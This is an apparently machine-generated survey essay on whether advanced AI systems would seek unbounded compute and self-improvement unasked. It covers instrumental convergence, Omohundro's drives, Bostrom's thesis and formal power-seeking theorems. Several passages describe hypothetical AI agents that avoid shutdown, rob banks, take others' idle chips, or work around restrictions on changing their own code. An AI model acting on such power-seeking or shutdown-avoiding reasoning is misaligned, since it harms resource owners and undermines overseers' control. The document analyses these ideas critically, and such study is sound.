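# Whether advanced AI systems would pursue unbounded computation and self-improvement without being directed to

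## The objection that no one needs unlimited computing power

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) builds better AI, which then does the same. Some people expect it to make machines far more capable than humans, perhaps beyond human control. Others doubt it would ever start, partly because they think no one would have a motive to pursue it. Improvement takes computing power, or compute, which means chips and time on them. Compute costs money, and people normally stop paying for it once they have what they wanted. These skeptics conclude that nobody has a reason to want an AI system that gathers compute and improves itself forever, so nobody will ask for one.

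The objection targets an idea that the mathematician Irving John Good put forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and reconstructs this argument in *The Singularity* (2010).

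The argument moves from what a machine could do to what would happen without justifying the step. Chalmers supplies the missing condition, which is that the sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". To object that no one needs unlimited computing power is to deny that condition, since the machines might be able to go on but not do so.

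Current definitions of recursive self-improvement differ over what does the improving. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, describes a single system that improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to improve further. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes something more like an automated industry, reserving the term for AI research and development that needs no human intervention. It notes that people still set the research priorities today. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" in the phrase is, since the more capable system may be a new one that an older system built. Both usages fit the broad definition. Neither establishes who wanted the process, because a company could order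 a research loop once and then leave it to run without intervention.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some result. Its final goal is what it pursues as an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because doing so helps achieve a final goal. If someone tells an agent to book a flight, booking the flight is the final goal and logging in to the airline's website is an instrumental one.

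### The argument in four steps

The objection runs as follows:

1. Every task that people want done needs a finite amount of compute.
2. AI systems do what people direct them to do.
3. So nobody would direct an AI system to gain compute or ability without limit.
4. So unlimited self-improvement will not happen.

This objection makes a good deal of sense. Translating a book takes a limited amount of computation, and once the translation is finished, another warehouse of chips would add very little besides cost.

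Even if some finite amount of compute is enough for each task, it does not follow that any one amount is enough for every task, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one. If people keep thinking of harder things to ask for, their demand for compute can grow without limit even though each request is finite. The objector therefore also has to show that human wants level off, which is a claim about people that needs its own evidence.

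The conclusion also needs the stronger premise that AI systems do *only* what people direct them to do, since a system that follows directions may do other things as well. Good himself did not take obedience for granted. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the closing condition of his famous passage, which many writers omit. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

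The four steps have no canonical author, though several writers have held parts of them. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski came closest in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words. He lists the premises behind the fear of runaway AI, the last of which is that an AI would want to improve itself whatever its goals were. He counters this premise with the example of his old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He says that the claim that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself recursively rests on unwarranted assumptions about motivation. The roommate shows that a person can be very able without being ambitious, but one human example tells us little about how often this would be true of systems that companies build and train to get things done. Cegłowski also makes no claim about how much compute a task needs.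 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a point-by-point reply, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

An older version of the objection relied on what AI systems lacked. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argued that AIs would need desires, plans and intentions to take over, and that there had been no progress towards these. The claim about plans is now out of date. AISI describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. Whether these agents have anything that should be called "desire" is a separate question, but the objection can no longer assume that AI systems are unable to pursue a result over many steps.

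The closest discussion of this objection in academic philosophy is by Chalmers. He uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that people or machines are disinclined to continue or actively prevent it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all. He also replies that one system of greater than human ability that strongly values building still greater ones might be enough to continue the process, if it came first. If it came later, other systems might hold it in check. For the objection to hold, it is therefore not enough that most developers and most systems have no use for endless improvement.

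This dispute about whether AI systems would want unlimited computing power is easily confused with a dispute about how fast they could improve, which does not depend on what anyone wants. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that improvement would slow down because good ideas become harder to find. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity. Chipmakers sustained it between 1971 and 2014 only by adding labour and capital, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the present feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

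Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. He uses the comparison only to explain growth, but it also helps to distinguish two objections. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite that could sustain a chain reaction, which a neutron-absorbing rod held in check. When Fermi had the rod drawn far enough out, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Thorstad and Naam doubt that AI self-improvement can sustain itself in this way. The objection from need allows that it might, but holds that nobody has any reason to start it and let it run unchecked.

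### What "unbounded" can mean

Taken literally, unbounded improvement is infinite. Chalmers describes how that could come about on paper. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

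2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, but Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule this out. So if "unlimited" means infinite, the objection's conclusion is true, but it would be true whatever people wanted.

More often, "unbounded" means that nobody has planned a stopping point. The process is finite at every moment and ends when money or chips run out, or when someone intervenes. Many human undertakings are unbounded in this way, such as a company that makes engines with no plan for a final one.

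In its least demanding sense, "unlimited" means only far beyond what exists today. Thorstad reports that most advocates of an intelligence explosion have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Two of them set the minimum at two to three orders, or a hundred to a thousand times the human level. It is doubtful that anyone can measure intelligence on such a scale, but the target is finite, and so is the number of generations needed to reach it. In Chalmers's formal version of the argument, if each generation is better than the last by a factor of δ, a hundredfold gain takes log<sub>δ</sub> 100 generations. With gains of 10 per cent (δ = 1.1), that is 49 generations, and a thousandfold gain takes 73.

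A very large but finite amount of computing power would be enough for the danger people fear, and much less might be. AI Impacts, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the case for catastrophe before criticising it. In one version, highly destructive ideas are available to minds "only mildly beyond our own". In another, AI systems with bad goals gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Neither version involves an infinite quantity, so showing that nobody needs infinite compute is not enough to reassure. An objector would have to show that nobody will want, and no system will take, a very large finite amount. The fact that every task is finite does not support that claim, because a finite task can be enormous.

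### What counts as direction

The word "directed" is just as ambiguous. In the clearest case, a developer explicitly tells a system to design its own replacement. But a request can also imply a means without naming it. Someone who asks for the most accurate forecast possible doesn't mention chips, even though more chips may make the forecast more accurate.

Training can also direct a system, even if nobody puts the direction into words. Salvaggio describes a common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model produces text to reach an answer that a program can check. When the answer is right, the developers adjust the model to produce more text of that kind. If taking extra compute happened to raise the model's score, the same adjustment would make the model more likely to take it, though the developers never asked for this and might not notice it.

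Last, a system might seek compute although no order, request or reward pointed that way, because compute serves some other goal that it has.

These differences are a problem for the objection, because it is most convincing when "direct" changes meaning between its two claims. If directing a system means giving it an explicit order, it is at least plausible that nobody would direct one to improve without limit, but it is false that systems do only what people direct. A coding agent opens files and runs programs that no one mentioned, and it would be useless if it didn't. If directing also includes whatever a request implies and whatever training rewards, systems stay much closer to what people direct. But people give such directions carelessly, so it is no longer safe to say that nobody would ever direct a system towards more compute than the job is worth.

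### Where the argument can break

One weakness of this objection is that it assumes an agent with a finite task will want only finite resources. An agent can fully achieve a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, but more resources can always further an open-ended goal, such as making as many as possible. Ordinary requests are often open-ended without anyone meaning much by it ("as cheap as you can"). Even with a limited goal, a maximiser, an agent that always picks the option it expects to serve its goal best, may keep seeking computing power. Some doubt always remains about whether it made exactly a million paperclips, and more computing power allows more checking. Such endless checking is called over-verification. A satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough by a fixed standard, can stop more easily.

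There is some evidence that the amount of compute a task needs is not fixed, even now. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on the compute its test agents may use changes how hard a task they can solve. This is far from showing that any task needs endless compute, but it means that the point at which more compute becomes useless depends on what people hope to get done.

The argument can also fail if a system develops goals that nobody gave it. Training might leave it with a final goal its developers did not choose, or it might seek compute as an instrumental goal in the service of a harmless final one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that the second is to be expected. Their thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, serve almost any final goal. Yudkowsky makes the related point that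 uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, whereas a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle unless its preferences forbid them, and might buy or steal the hardware it lacks. This holds only if the agent would gain from the extra hardware, and Cegłowski's example of his roommate illustrates why that has to be shown.

Finally, people may direct AI systems to pursue unbounded computation and self-improvement. Good gave one reason to do so in the paper that started the discussion, where he expressed the belief that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Another reason is rivalry: when Chalmers raised the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such machines, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first. Perrigo (2026) reports in *A New Report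 Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* that AI companies are already working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

An order of this kind would defeat the objection even if every AI system were perfectly obedient, but it would leave open whether a system would seek more compute unasked. Carrying out the order might not even require a system that seeks anything, if the researcher Eric Drexler is right that many separate AI tools, each doing a bounded job, could together drive the improvement.

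## Why more computing power and ability help with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) made an early case for expecting AI systems to seek computing power without being told to. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would develop certain tendencies, including tendencies to improve themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

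He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", even if nobody builds them in. That qualification makes the claim more modest than it sounds, but also harder to test. When a system doesn't try to gain resources, a defender of the claim can always answer that its designers counteracted the drive.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his Memphis presentation, calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system works inside. A powerful enough system can also change its own software and hardware. If it finds a better algorithm or a faster way to learn, it performs better from then on. Self-improvement will therefore often look like a good option, even though the goal doesn't mention it.

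Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs compute to search for moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to get more of both. It also has reason to make its search more efficient early on, because the work of improving it is done once and the benefit lasts for the rest of the robot's working life. Omohundro thinks the robot might break into computers and rob banks, since nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

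The same reasoning is meant to cover goals that have nothing to do with chess. All computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and energy. In a sentence from the 2008 paper that Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* quotes, Omohundro concludes that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". (Arbital is a wiki largely about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.)

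This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of example, though. The robot's goal is open-ended, since it can always win another game, and the robot cares about nothing else. A robot with only one game to win this evening would gain far less from a course in computer science, and a robot that also cared about the law would have a reason not to rob banks. Omohundro accepts the second point and recommends building cooperative goals into such systems.

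He is less hopeful about blocking self-improvement directly. In the talk he imagines a system that feels something like nausea at the thought of changing its own code. He predicts that it would treat the nausea as another obstacle to get around, perhaps by building a separate agent to run the changed program for it. This is plausible if the designers forbid one method of self-improvement and the system still has reason to look for another, but much less plausible if the system's goal counts any kind of self-improvement as a loss, because then it would gain nothing from a workaround.

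### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named instrumental convergence and gave its standard statement. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

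The thesis matters to Bostrom because he also thinks that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable system's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. If he is right, nobody can infer an advanced system's goals from its intelligence, but it may still be possible to predict some of the means it will use to pursue them.

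One of those means is cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions and is more likely to get what it is after. Bostrom immediately allows a number of exceptions:

- An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own.
- Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and a larger mind needs more storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to know less.
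- An agent may have a final goal that requires it to stay ignorant of certain facts.
- Its dealings with others, such as a need to make binding commitments, may give it reasons to stay as it is.

Bostrom's example of the second exception is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. After that it needs to process less information, and it digests part of its own brain.

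Bostrom also doubts that agents would remove every irrationality. Omohundro expects them to, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A system that removed all such faults would become a maximiser. Bostrom replies that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and it saves effort by leaving them alone.

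Bostrom's strongest claim about cognitive enhancement is that an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if its goals were "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence, and so shape the future as it liked. This will not persuade someone who thinks people only ever give AI systems limited goals, since they deny that such an agent will exist.

Bostrom goes further on resources, arguing that a superintelligence without rivals would not settle for a modest amount, such as enough compute to run its own mind. More compute would let it think faster and for longer, and it could use spare matter for backups and defences. Advanced technology would also make resources very easy to obtain. An agent that could build one self-replicating spacecraft could gradually colonise much of the observable universe with a single launch. Even an agent that cared only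 about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that would work out better ways of using the planet. The benefits of further resources would shrink steeply, but the effort needed to obtain them would keep falling too, so Bostrom thinks the expansion might well go on indefinitely. He applies this even to an agent that has to make only a fixed number of paperclips.

Present conditions are closer to the exceptions than to the rule that more resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom says that agents without the technology to expand easily may often find that more resources are not worth the investment. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find nothing left to take. Chips in 2026 are expensive and already have owners. An AI system that wanted more of them would have to weigh their price, which the superintelligence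 Bostrom describes could almost ignore.

### What has to be true of the system

Bostrom infers what an agent would do from what would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the claim about what an agent would do is separate and much harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Arbital, which is far more sympathetic to the instrumental convergence thesis, adds that an action can help without being the best option available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 ticket from another seller.

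To get from "this would help" to "the system will do it", a defender of the thesis needs at least four premises:

1. The system has a goal about the state of the world.
2. It plans ahead, over a long enough period for the improvement to pay off.
3. It sees that more compute or ability would help.
4. It can get them at a cost it finds acceptable, and has no better option.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes similar conditions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he argued that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power if their objectives were faulty. In a February 2025 essay, he says he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and sets out what an AI system would need before it sought power in dangerous ways.

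The first premise rules out more systems than it may seem to. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an ordinary chess program has a goal only within the positions and moves its programmers defined. Seizing a data centre is not a chess move, so the program's search will never include that option, however much computing power it has. This is true of such programs, but Omohundro stipulates that his robot acts in the world and has the goal of winning games there. The objection does show that a system can be superhuman at a task and still have no use for anything outside it.

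Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes left to finish a coding task. Extra compute might be useful in principle, but the system may not have time to break into other machines and use it. He thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short to give even a very able agent a reason to gather resources on a large scale. Others take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

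According to Arbital, the third premise requires a system to understand that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more resources. Training that rewards taking compute might lead a system to seek more of it without that understanding. Arbital judged in 2016 that machine learning systems were not yet advanced enough for this behaviour to be expected. By 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents met many of his conditions for agency and motivation.

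He finds the fourth premise the least certain, even for superintelligent agents. In his example, an employee considers hacking into her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants money that she would have to spend on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. An AI agent deciding whether to take compute without permission would face a similar choice. The usefulness of compute affects how much the agent wants it, but only partly settles that consideration and leaves the other three open. All four matter less if the agent is so powerful that it can hardly fail and has many ways to succeed, as much of the older literature assumes.

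A tool that answers single questions, such as a language model that translates a paragraph and then stops, fails most of these premises. It fails the first because it has no goal beyond the translation, the second because its work ends with the answer, and the fourth because it can only produce text and has no means of acquiring chips. It may come close to meeting the third, since many language models can explain that a larger model would translate better, but this information does not affect what the tool does.

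The tool's safety doesn't necessarily extend to what people build with it. If a developer gives the same model a long-term objective, lets it run programs and feeds the results back to it, the combined system may meet all four premises. Carlsmith notes that his analysis applies to an agent as a whole, even when its parts are separate, more limited AI systems. He also expects that people could get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that lack the prerequisites, so nobody has to make this change to benefit from AI.

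### How much improvement is worth having

Even if a system meets all four premises and seeks to improve itself, how far it would go is still an open question. Thorstad points out that the usual statements of instrumental convergence don't specify how much power a system would seek. He hopes to receive his salary every month, for example, which is a way of pursuing resources, but he has no wish to rule the world. He is responding to the argument that AI will disempower humanity, and he concludes that neither the informal case nor the theorems on power-seeking show that AI would seek power to that extreme.

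An agent can have a good reason to improve itself and an equally good reason to stop. Suppose an agent's task will take 1,000 hours at its present speed, and it wants only to finish as soon as possible. If it first spends 100 hours doubling its speed, the task will take 500 hours, for a total of 600.

Whether further doublings are worthwhile depends on how much work they need. If each needs the same amount as the first, the second takes only 50 hours, because the agent already works twice as fast. The task then takes 250 hours, for a total of 100 + 50 + 250 = 400 hours. A third doubling reduces the total to 300, and further ones bring it ever closer to 200. But improvements often get harder to find. If each doubling needs four times the work of the last, the second takes 200 hours and the third takes 400. The total falls to 550 hours after two doublings but rises to 825 after three, so the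 agent should stop after two.

Buying chips falls somewhere in between. An agent that doubles its speed by doubling its number of chips has to buy twice as many each time. If the price per chip stays the same and the agent works to earn the money, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

| Doublings before starting the task | Total hours if each doubling needs the same work | Total hours if each needs twice the work of the last | Total hours if each needs four times the work of the last |
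|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 400 | 450 | 550 |
| 3 | 300 | 425 | 825 |
| 4 | 250 | 462.5 | 1,562.5 |

There is a general rule behind these figures. Let *W* be the work in the task and *c* the work that the next doubling needs, both in hours at the agent's original speed, and let *s* be the agent's current speed as a multiple of the original. Without the doubling, the agent needs *W*/*s* more hours. With it, the agent needs *c*/*s* hours to improve and then *W*/2*s* hours for the task. The doubling saves time only if

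*c* < *W*/2

So a doubling is worthwhile if it needs less than half as much work as the task does. (A doubling that needs more could still be worthwhile if later ones needed much less work.) For the 1,000-hour task, the limit is 500 hours. If every doubling needs 100 hours of work, all of them fall under the limit, but if the work quadruples each time, from 100 to 400 to 1,600 hours, the third doubling exceeds it. For a 10-hour task, the limit is 5 hours, so even the first doubling is a mistake. It would take 100 hours and the task would then take 5, for a total of 105 hours instead of 10.

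Longer tasks justify more improvement, but not in proportion. In the fourfold case, a million-hour task justifies seven doublings, only five more than the 1,000-hour task. Even when every doubling saves time, the savings soon become tiny. If each doubling takes the same amount of work, the tenth saves about 47 minutes. If the agent also had to spend an hour testing each new version, and could not speed up the testing, it would stop after nine doublings.

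The result changes when the goal is open-ended. Omohundro's chess robot has no last game, so its total work, *W*, has no limit, and halving it always saves more than the work needed to double the robot's computing power. If the robot doesn't mind when it wins its games, every doubling it can make is worth making. If it could always double again, it would never start playing chess.

"Useful for almost any goal" and "useful without limit" are therefore different claims. The first is true if most goals leave room for some worthwhile improvement. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for the second, at least for energy: for every plan the agent could follow, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may well meet this condition, but one that has 1,000 hours of work and finds each doubling four times as hard as the last does not. Arbital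 makes an exception for agents that have bounded tasks and count their impact on the world as a drawback, though it expects that engineers would have to make a deliberate effort to build them.

An essay for The Roots of Progress makes the economic version of this point. According to the essay, there is no commercial reason to build systems that spend vast resources on tiny gains, and companies will probably want systems that understand return on investment. One published reply is that an agent considers a cost only if that cost is part of its goal. Developers would have to include it in the goal, and a capable agent might find ways around what they wrote.

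The doubling example helps show where each side is right. The agent stopped after two doublings without any added penalty for self-improvement, because its goal was to finish early and improving itself took time. But the example counts only the agent's own hours. If the agent could take over other people's idle chips with six minutes' work, the first doubling would cut even the 10-hour task to 5.1 hours, and three doublings would be worthwhile even if each needed four times the work of the last. Most of the loss would fall on the chips' owners, and the agent would have no reason to hold back unless it cared about them or expected to be caught. It might also have reasons to be wary of the more capable system it would become, and Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such reasons could be decisive.

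## What the formal results on power-seeking do and do not prove

Omohundro and Bostrom supported instrumental convergence with examples, which can be unrepresentative. Several researchers have since tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. If they could prove that most possible goals give an agent a reason to gain power, anyone who expects a particular system not to seek more compute would need to explain why it is an exception.

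### A fork with three endings

The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). A case with three end states shows the main idea. An agent at a fork can go left to end state A, or right to a junction that leads to either B or C. It stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches, and its reward depends only on which one that is.

An onlooker who doesn't know what the agent wants might draw a reward for each end state at random from the same range of numbers. Each of the three states is then equally likely to get the highest reward. The right path is the better choice two times in three because it can lead to either B or C, even though neither has any advantage over A.

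The same fraction appears without random draws. Take three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 1, and assign them in every possible order:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Left |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Swapping the rewards of A and B turns both assignments that favour the left path into ones that favour the right. The remaining two assignments, in which C is best, also favour the right path.

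Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures available after going right include a copy of every future available after going left, and the agent cannot reach either set by another route. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements of them favour going right as favour going left. This is the sense in which "most" goals favour keeping options open.

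The majority can be large. If the right-hand path led to 999 end states and the left-hand path to one, the right-hand path would be best 999 times in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply their results to shutdown, which researchers often model as a single state an agent can never leave. In their Pac-Man example, the player dies by moving left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by moving elsewhere. For most possible rewards in the game, a patient player does best by staying alive, though few of these rewards resemble the usual score.

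They define an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*(*s*, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience: a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a position that leads only to A has power 1/2. The junction that leads to B or C has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. (This matches the two-in-three chance only because the draws are uniform. Another distribution would change the average reward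 but not the chance.)

The option that gives an agent more power is not always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move keeps three final destinations within reach and another keeps only two of them. The first move gives the agent more power, but it is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards, because it is a longer route to the two destinations that the second move also reaches.

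The theorems also rest on several assumptions:

- The agent behaves optimally, always taking the action that leads to the most reward. Turner and colleagues accept that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments.
- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Most real tasks hide something.
- The environment is symmetric, so that one set of futures really does contain a copy of the other. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, it is enough for the final destinations to match. Irregular randomness can spoil even that.
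- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify good rewards.

None of the theorems is about acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

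### When taking resources pays

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides a universe into regions. At each step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in them, and its actions may consume or produce resources. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the total value it places on the regions' final states.

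*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* centers on the "cheap lunch", a plan that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields extra, such as building solar panels. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with its best plan, it loses nothing by carrying it out. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from that region. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region somewhat, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

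They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about one region of four 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region of four bits, where humans live. If it leaves the neighbouring region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to convert the other two, and finishes with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the neighbouring region instead, it has enough energy to convert all four of its own.

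In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds this plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning with little care for their welfare. Designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the human region, and he expects them to make it large, which would lead the agent to move resources into that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's partial answer is that weight alone does not protect anyone. An agent that cares about the human region still turns nearly every bit there into a 1 or burns it, which is good for the inhabitants only if they want 1s. Designers would therefore have to get the content of the goal right as well as its weight. This problem of specifying goals is serious, but the theorems do not measure how hard it is.

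The agent in this toy universe also has only a finite use for resources. Once every bit it cares about is a 1, more energy doesn't help. The agent could still take more without losing anything, but no theorem shows that it would. The model therefore supports the claim that an agent takes resources as long as they improve the final result, which is weaker than the claim that it takes them forever.

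### What a count of goals can show

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the better choice under most goals.

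For example, the fork could have three end states in place of A, in which the agent counts sheep, goats or cows forever. The left path would then lead to three of the five end states, so it would be best three times in five.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive options. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see the animals as nearly the same and value them alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, so it no longer matters that shutdown is only one state. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have a simple way to keep AI harmless.

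Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that avoids most of this difficulty. On his simplest definition, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can do everything it could do in the other, and something more. An agent that stays switched on can usually still choose to do nothing or to switch itself off later, so it keeps roughly the options that shutdown would have given it. This holds even if shutdown is divided into many states. Tarsney admits that the comparison is somewhat idealised, since waiting can have disadvantages.

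Equal counting also ignores how designers choose goals. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the correct moral values among these actions would favour something other than helping, but Thorstad sees no reason to expect an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation to do anything else. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true but is not established by the theorem.

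In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the assumption that goals are random. His agent, Sia, has randomly drawn desires, so how much she values one outcome gives no information about how much she values another. In a one-off choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. Her rationality therefore gives no reason to expect that, in such a choice, she would gather resources rather than leave them alone.

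Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to make choices that give her more choices later.

The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value is an average of several random values. That average is usually middling, and a middling option is seldom the best of several. Suppose Sia can choose among three acts. One has a guaranteed outcome, and each of the others is a coin flip between two outcomes of its own. If her values follow a normal distribution, the act with the guaranteed outcome is best about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias.

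He finds no separate bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, the two items on Bostrom's list that matter most here. He concludes that the results for random desires support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

One reply is that real desires are not independent in this way. Someone who wants a clean house values nearly all worlds with a clean house more than nearly all worlds without one. Another reply is that improving tools early may make many more plans possible. An agent might make a million small changes, or it might first improve its tools and then make 999,999 larger ones. Random desires favour neither of two fixed plans, but if better tools make many more plans possible, the bias towards later choices that Gallow identifies applies.

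In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow accepted that there is a bias in this direction. He added that actions with more later choices also leave more to chance, which creates a bias the other way, and said he had no idea which is stronger. He also asked his critics what probabilities they would assign to Sia's desires instead. This is a fair question, because the answer to the problem depends on those probabilities.

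The bias towards preserving one's desires could count against self-improvement if the improvement might change what the agent wants. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Helpful compared with what

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious definition, that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, requires a baseline for comparison, and the natural candidates fail.

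If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, because it can't make the goal more likely than the baseline does. But suppose a department will hire a job applicant if he does nothing and reject him if he does anything else. Doing nothing then guarantees him the job, yet on this baseline it doesn't promote his goal. If the baseline is instead not doing the action in question, a different case causes trouble. Suppose the applicant can secure the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and will write to one if he doesn't write to the other. Writing to the head of department then doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

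Sharadin's preferred fix is to define promotion as a comparison between two actions. Writing to the head of department promotes the applicant's goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn him down, but not compared with writing to the dean. The claim that gathering resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative action.

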